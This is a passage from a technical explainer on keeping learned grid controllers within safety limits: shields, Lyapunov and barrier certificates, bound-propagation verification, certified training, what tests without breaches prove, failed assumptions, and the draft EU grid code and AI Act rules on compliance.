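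Haider and Mason warn that exchanging multipliers may expose information about constraints. For example, if a site's multiplier rises from 0.40 to 0.55 in one update with a step size of 0.05, anyone who knows the step size can divide 0.15 by 0.05 and learn that the site was 3 kW over its limit. Once the multiplier settles, it is the site's shadow price, from which a competitor can learn how much extra capacity is worth to the site.

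In Jin and colleagues' general algorithm, the sites share both policies and multipliers, but each site's cost-estimating network stays private. Plain averaging of the policies doesn't use the multipliers, so the sites can keep those private too. The policy parameters may also leak information, and Mukherjee and colleagues suggest encrypting what the sites send.

### Local layers and shields after averaging

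A final layer that clips the battery's action to 2 kW has no learned parameters, so averaging can't change it. The layer reduces the averaged controller's charging command from 2.25 kW to 2 kW, which brings both sites back within their limits. A shield that uses each site's own measurements and model also brings both sites back within their limits.

Safety layers with learned parts are less robust to averaging. Suppose two sites, one at each end of a street, learn how much each kilowatt raises their voltage. The value is 0.002 pu at the start of the street and 0.006 pu at the end, so averaging their models gives 0.004 pu. With 0.02 pu to spare, the layer lets both batteries raise their output by 5 kW, which raises the voltage at the end of the street by 0.03 pu and breaks the limit. The sites should therefore keep such models local even if they share the policy. POLICEd RL would need a new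 check after every round of averaging because its proof covers only one set of weights.

These layers do not protect the transformer if each one enforces only its own house's 10 kW limit, because five houses can then draw 50 kW together. The local limits, such as 8 kW per house or 2.4 units per farm, have to add up to the shared limit. In DairyGridEnv, a farm's demand can reach 2.6 units, and its battery must then discharge at 0.2 units or more to stay within 2.4. A layer that enforced this would prevent every overload without any communication, as long as no battery ran out.

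To use the capacity better, a coordinator can measure the load and send each house a new limit every few minutes. If the connection fails, the houses can return to their fixed shares. To make this switch safe, each temporary limit needs an expiry time, and the coordinator must not reassign the capacity before then. Otherwise, a house could keep drawing 10 kW under its old limit while its neighbours use the same capacity, and together they could overload the transformer.

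## What a guarantee of compliance rests on

Fixed shares of 8 kW protect a street's transformer only if every meter reads correctly, no battery runs out and the transformer can carry 40 kW. Every other way of keeping a learned controller within its limits also depends on conditions like these. A controller's "safety guarantee" can be a proof about an idealised training algorithm or a record of passing a few thousand tests.

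### Six kinds of guarantee

| Guarantee | What it asserts | What it assumes | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence in the limit | Training ends at a policy that meets the constraint, usually on average | Accurate gradients, small steps, sometimes convexity | Lagrangian methods |
| Bound with high probability | A policy or safe set is sound with a stated confidence | Enough independent data, bounded errors | Robust safe gradient flow, safe sets learned from data |
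| Compliance by construction | Every action lies in the permitted set | The set is correct and never empty | Output layers |
| Staying in a recoverable set | The system can always avoid a later breach | A model that covers the real system, bounded disturbances, a safe start | Shields |
| Formal verification | A property holds for every state in a region | A correct model, fixed network weights | Verifiers for trained networks |
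| Statistical testing | The breach rate is below some value with a stated confidence | Independent runs under the same conditions as in use | Trials and simulations |

The rows are not ranked. An output layer gives an exact guarantee about the action but none about the voltage that follows. A trial on real equipment gives a much weaker bound, but it covers sensors, delays and software faults that a proof may leave out.

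Krasowski and colleagues use a coarser division into soft constraints, probabilistic guarantees and hard guarantees. They call a method provably safe only if the hard guarantee holds both during and after training, so verifying a finished network is not enough.

Methods also differ in what the engineer must have before learning starts. In the comparison by Hashimoto and colleagues, constrained policy optimisation needs a cost signal and a workable update, while a shield needs a model of whatever affects safety. Methods that gradually enlarge a safe region need a small initial one. Others need a recovery controller or a way to reset the system.

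Hashimoto and colleagues' own guarantee, a 99% chance of staying inside the safe set for an hour in the earlier example, also depends on a confidence η in the set they compute from data. If η is 95%, the set has at least a 95% chance of being sound. The hourly figure comes to 0.99²⁴, or 79%, over a day if the set is sound, but the theorem gives no bound if it isn't. The proof also requires a separate, independently collected data set for each of the 60 one-minute steps.

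### Lyapunov and barrier certificates

Formal verification replaces tests at sample points with a proof that covers every state in a region. The proof needs a model of the plant as well as the network, because the network determines only the action and the limit usually applies to the result of that action. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to write such a proof as an inequality that a program can check.

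One approach uses a *Lyapunov function*, V, which is zero when the system is at its target and positive everywhere else. The controller must make it fall at every step:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ) × V(state), with κ > 0

Suppose a learned controller regulates the voltage on a street, and each step reduces the deviation from the target by 20%. If V is the size of the deviation, the condition holds with κ = 0.2. A voltage that starts within 0.05 pu of the target stays within that band and gradually returns to the target.

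Real voltages also fluctuate for reasons the controller can't influence. If these disturbances add at most v to V in each step, the system stays in the set where V ≤ ρ as long as v/κ ≤ ρ. For a band of 0.05 pu and κ = 0.2, v can be at most 0.01 pu. From the edge of the band, the next deviation is then at most 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.05 pu, which is still within the band.

Verifiers of this kind check rectangular regions, but the set where V ≤ ρ usually has curved edges, so Li and colleagues draw a rectangle around it. For every state in the rectangle, the verifier must prove either that the state lies outside the set, or that V falls and the next state is in the rectangle. States outside the set are exempt because V often doesn't fall in the rectangle's corners, which no run starting inside the set reaches.

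With a *barrier certificate*, a verifier proves that the trained network's own actions satisfy the condition on control barrier functions in every safe state, so a shield doesn't have to enforce it one action at a time. In the earlier example, a battery with a reserve of 4 kWh could discharge at no more than 0.5 kW for each kilowatt-hour above the reserve. A network that discharges at 0.4 kW for each kilowatt-hour above the reserve passes in every safe state. One that always discharges at 1 kW passes with 6 kWh stored but fails with 5 kWh, and the verifier can return that state as a counterexample.

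### Propagating bounds through a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple operations, so a program can bound its output by bounding each operation in turn. Suppose demand D can be anything from 4 to 10 kW, and a tiny network sets the battery's power to

a = 4.8 − 1.5 × max(0, D − 5)

The function max(0, z) is the ReLU unit common in neural networks. The house draws D + a from the grid, and this draw peaks at 9.8 kW when demand is 5 kW. The verifier has to prove that the draw never exceeds 10 kW without testing every level of demand, since there are infinitely many.

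The crudest method records only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The ReLU term lies between 0 and 5, so *a* lies between −2.7 and +4.8 kW, and the house might draw up to 10 + 4.8 = 14.8 kW. This bound is far too high because it combines the highest demand with the fastest charging, which never occur together.

The verifier that Li and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN, preserves the link between demand and charging by enclosing each nonlinear function between straight lines. The line D − 5 is never above max(0, D − 5), so

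D + a ≤ D + 4.8 − 1.5 × (D − 5) = 12.3 − 0.5D

Over the whole demand range, the right side is at most 10.3 kW. This is much closer to the limit but still above it, so the program splits the range at 5 kW. Below 5 kW, the ReLU term is zero and the house draws at most 5 + 4.8 = 9.8 kW. Above 5 kW, the line and the ReLU term are identical, and 12.3 − 0.5D is again at most 9.8 kW. Together, the two cases prove that the house stays within the limit for every demand from 4 to 10 kW. A line with two-thirds of the slope would have given 9.8 kW without a split, and verifiers can also search for such slopes.

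α,β-CROWN first uses gradient descent to search for a counterexample, since a single one disproves compliance. If it finds none, it calculates bounds for the whole region, and if these are inconclusive, it repeatedly splits the region into smaller pieces. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of these pieces at once. The result is "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

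The number of pieces limits the size of the system that can be verified. If every state variable needed ten slices, two variables would give 100 pieces, six would give a million and twelve a trillion. Checking 50,000 pieces at a time would take one round of calculation for two variables, 20 for six and 20 million for twelve. Real verifiers do better because they split only where the bounds are inconclusive. The Lyapunov example in Li and colleagues' tutorial has two state variables, but it is meant to demonstrate the method and doesn't show the largest system the method can handle. Still, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) warn in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* that exact verification can be difficult to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks.

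### Turning the bound into a training loss

A controller trained only for reward may be unsafe, or safe but hard to verify. *Certified training* addresses both by adding the verifier's bound to the loss. This works because the bound is a differentiable function of the network's weights.

Suppose the battery's network is now a = b − k × max(0, D − 5), with b = 5 and k = 0.8. At a demand of 10 kW, the house draws 11 kW. The straight-line bound has its maximum at the same point:

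U = 10 + b − 5k = 11

The loss includes the excess, max(0, U − 10), whose slope is 1 in b and −5 in k. Ignoring the reward, one update with a step size of 0.04 lowers b to 4.96 and raises k to 1. The bound falls to 9.96 kW, which proves that the new network complies at every demand from 4 to 10 kW. An ordinary penalty acts only on the demands in the training batch.

Training on a bound makes the controller somewhat more cautious than necessary. The controller in the previous example never drew more than 9.8 kW, but its first bound was 10.3 kW, so training on that bound would have reduced its charging for no benefit. A tighter bound sacrifices less reward but takes longer to compute, and it must be computed at every training update.

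Engineers can also alternate between training and verification. The verifier searches for a state that breaks the condition, the engineer adds that state to the training data, and they repeat this until the search finds none. Li and colleagues' tutorial covers both this method and certified training. Because a search can miss counterexamples, the last round still has to end with a complete verification.

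Harapanahalli and Coogan train a controller together with a certificate that formally guarantees *contraction*, which means that any two runs of the system move closer together over time, according to a measure of distance that the program also learns. They calculate the certificate's bounds with existing software for neural networks.

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) applies certified training to a power grid with 118 buses, the nodes where lines, generators and customers connect. Its neural networks are fast substitutes for a solver that finds the cheapest generator outputs within the grid's limits. Because they don't control anything in a feedback loop, verification doesn't have to account for how the system changes from one step to the next, which helps explain why the method works on a grid this large.

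During training, the method penalises the worst violation that the CROWN bounds allow. One of its networks predicts the voltages, which determine the full state of the grid, so a program can verify all the operating limits over the whole range of inputs after training. This proof does not yet establish compliance, and the paper acknowledges that a worst-case bound of 0.35 pu might still need to fall before widespread use. The voltage network also took much longer to train. Total supply and demand matched to within 1%, but balancing power at each bus remained difficult in large systems.

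### What a test without breaches shows

When a system is too large to verify, the evidence has to come from tests. If each run has a probability p of containing a breach, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is 5%. A controller with a higher breach rate would be even less likely to pass, so an engineer who sees no breach in 3,000 runs can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. In general, if n runs all pass, the upper limit on the breach rate at this confidence level is roughly 3/n. If one run contains a breach, it takes about 4,740 runs to show the same 0.1% limit.

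A rate of 0.1% may still be too high. If each run lasts a day, that rate gives a 31% chance of at least one breach in a year. Showing with 95% confidence that the annual chance is below 1% would take about 109,000 days (298 years) without a breach. A manufacturer could collect that much data in a year from 298 houses if their breaches were independent, but a single cold evening can affect every house in the same town.

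Dependence between runs can make the result much weaker. Suppose 3,000 simulated runs use only 100 different days of weather, each repeated 30 times, and the weather alone decides whether a breach occurs. The test then has only 100 independent results, which show that the breach rate is below about 3%. Hydro-Québec's simulated microgrid controller broke no rules in 100 test days, so statistically that test also supports a bound of only about 3% per day. The shield's nine-minute simulations are stronger evidence, as long as the simulated equipment behaves like the real equipment.

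Choosing the best of several controllers also makes a passing result less reliable. If 20 controllers each have a true breach rate of 0.1%, each has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a breach, so there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The engineer can compensate by requiring about 6,000 runs from each, or can choose a controller first and then test it on new data. Retraining after a failure and repeating the same 3,000 scenarios has a similar flaw, because the controller may have learned those particular scenarios.

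These figures apply only to the conditions of the test. A test on 3,000 randomly chosen days has a 74% chance of missing a situation that arises on one day in 10,000. If the household buys a heat pump, its demand pattern changes, and the old test no longer bounds the breach rate.

### How the assumptions fail

Some methods explicitly account for errors and disturbances. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) designed a shield that calculates all the states a system could reach across the whole range of actions (*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*). The calculation includes the error from simplifying the system's equations. The shield then picks the action nearest to the network's proposal for which no disturbance within the assumed range can lead to an unsafe state.

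Suppose a meter shows a street voltage of 1.08 pu, the limit is 1.10 pu and each extra kilowatt of battery output adds 0.004 pu. With perfect information, the battery could raise its output by up to 5 kW. If other equipment may add up to 0.003 pu, only 4.25 kW is safe. If the meter may also be wrong by up to 0.002 pu, the safe increase falls to 3.75 kW. The guarantee now covers both sources of uncertainty, but only up to the assumed sizes. If the meter has drifted and the true voltage is 1.086 pu, an increase of 3.75 kW brings it to 1.101 pu, above the limit, even if other equipment adds nothing.

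A frozen meter is harder to allow for than a slightly inaccurate one, because its error has no fixed bound. It keeps reporting its last reading, which may look normal while the voltage rises. Krasowski and colleagues assume that the controller can observe the full state with bounded precision, and a frozen meter breaks that assumption. A second meter or a check on the age of each reading can detect the fault, but the controller then needs an action that is safe to take without the frozen meter's reading.

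The bound on disturbances usually comes from measurements. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest choosing it so that the model can reproduce everything recorded on the real system, a procedure called *conformance checking*. But larger disturbances than those recorded can still occur. If one year is much like another, there is an even chance that next year's largest disturbance will exceed this year's. With ten years of records, the chance that next year's largest will exceed the recorded maximum is still one in eleven. The microgrid shield has the same weakness because it uses the fastest historical changes in demand and wind. Adding a margin above the recorded maximum would reduce the risk.

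Disturbances that slightly exceed the bound may have limited consequences. In the voltage example with κ = 0.2, raising the maximum disturbance from 0.01 to 0.012 pu per step would widen the band that the theorem can guarantee from 0.05 to 0.06 pu. Omitting a mechanism from the model is more serious. In the Iberian blackout, each plant that disconnected raised the voltage for the others, so a model with small, independent disturbances would have been wrong about both their size and their timing.

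A shield also needs a safe alternative to the action it rejects. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that a recovery controller, a reset or an emergency action may be unrealistic or undesirable in many physical systems. A home battery can often idle or discharge safely. But ride-through rules forbid a generator to switch off, the obvious fallback, during a short circuit while the voltage is above the required curve.

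Even a suitable fallback can fail. If a backup generator fails to start once in 100 attempts and the shield relies on it 20 times a year, it has an 18% chance of failing at least once in a year. Krasowski and colleagues also describe a common way of weakening the guarantee, *legal* or *passive* safety, which excludes unavoidable violations that others cause. That may be reasonable for a car that another driver hits from behind, but it is less so for a transformer, which overheats regardless of who is at fault.

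Finally, most proofs assume that the plant doesn't change. Suppose a 10 kWh battery needs 4 kWh to discharge at 2 kW from 5 p.m. to 7 p.m., so the controller keeps it at least 40% full at 5 p.m. If the capacity falls to 8 kWh after some years, a battery that is 40% full holds only 3.2 kWh and runs out at 6:36 p.m. Similarly, the certificate for a verified network applies to only one set of weights, so even a small update from retraining requires a new proof.

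### Showing compliance to a grid operator

Grid operators decide whether equipment may connect, based mainly on tests, simulations and certificates. The European Commission's draft generator code of July 2026 requires the owner to ensure that a generator complies for its whole lifetime, and the system operator to assess whether it does.

The procedure depends on the type of generator. For type A, which would include a 5 kW home battery, the owner has to use equipment certificates, and the operator has to accept those from an authorised certifier. A manufacturer could therefore certify a family of products instead of having every house tested. Owners of larger generators may carry out tests or rely on certificates. For type D, the largest, the operator first allows the owner to energise the site, then issues an interim permission to generate, which lasts 24 months by default. The operator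 gives final permission once the owner has resolved all outstanding issues. Two years without a breach would be useful evidence for a learned controller, but by the 3/n rule it would only show that the daily breach rate is below about 0.4%.

Much of the evidence for big plants comes from simulation models. On request, the owner must supply a model that accurately reflects the plant's behaviour and must check it against the compliance test results. For detailed studies of solar parks, wind parks and similar plants, the operator may require the model to include the plant-level controller. The operator may also ask for recordings from the real plant to compare with the model.

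A learned controller has one advantage here because its manufacturer can copy the network's exact weights into the model. The draft lets operators accept encrypted models, which would help protect the design. However, some cross-border stability studies need an open-source generic model. Standard models exist for conventional controllers, but a neural network may have no generic equivalent that behaves the same way during a fault.

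Passing a limited set of tests is also weaker evidence for a neural network than for a simple control law, whose behaviour between the test points is easier to predict. The draft partly allows for this by letting operators demand more tests or simulations if the evidence is insufficient, accept alternatives that are sufficient, and run their own simulations. A formal proof of the network's behaviour between test points could supplement the test results. The details will depend on national compliance schemes, which transmission operators would have to propose within 18 months after the code enters into force.

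The owner must notify the operator before any planned modification of a generator's technical capabilities that may affect compliance, and the operator can request new tests afterward. Retraining a controller would plausibly count as such a modification if the new weights change how the plant responds to a voltage dip. A controller that updates itself every night would be hard to handle under this procedure, unless the learned part stays within a fixed layer or shield that the operator has already assessed.

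It is unclear whether any grid operator or certifier has accepted a learned controller on such evidence. The Hydro-Québec microgrid study used a simulator, and the federated controllers for networked microgrids were tested on a real-time hardware test bed. These tests are useful preparation for a compliance test but do not replace it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for high-risk AI systems, which include those intended as safety components in the management and operation of electricity supply. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) lists risk management, data governance and human oversight among these duties. A 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

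Many learned controllers will probably fall outside this category. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Systems that only optimise cost or efficiency don't qualify. The organisation using the system must also be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. A household battery that saves money on electricity would fail both conditions.

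In *Critical Infrastructure*, the European Commission's page of draft examples, the electricity cases include forecasting, monitoring and perimeter surveillance, but no learned controller that acts on the grid. The closest cases concern traffic. A system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, while one that analyses traffic flow without triggering any changes is not. Among the electricity cases, a system that warns a control centre of possible outages is not high-risk, partly because it doesn't act by itself. By the same reasoning, a controller that a transmission operator uses to switch lines and prevent overloads would probably be high-risk.

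The design of the safeguards may therefore affect the legal classification. The Commission places a system that forecasts demand to optimise the grid outside the high-risk category because separate systems handle the core safety functions. A similar argument applies to a learned controller that only saves fuel while conventional relays enforce the limits. If a learned shield takes over the relays' task, the shield is more likely to count as a safety component. These are inferences from drafts, and the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are explicitly non-binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

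Technical standards would make compliance easier to demonstrate, because the Act presumes that a high-risk system conforming to an official harmonised standard meets the requirements that standard covers. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, and the others were still in development.

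McCann FitzGerald notes that high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must bring theirs into compliance by August 2030. A learned controller's exemption will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change. Routine retraining on new demand data seems less likely to count than giving the controller a new protective function.
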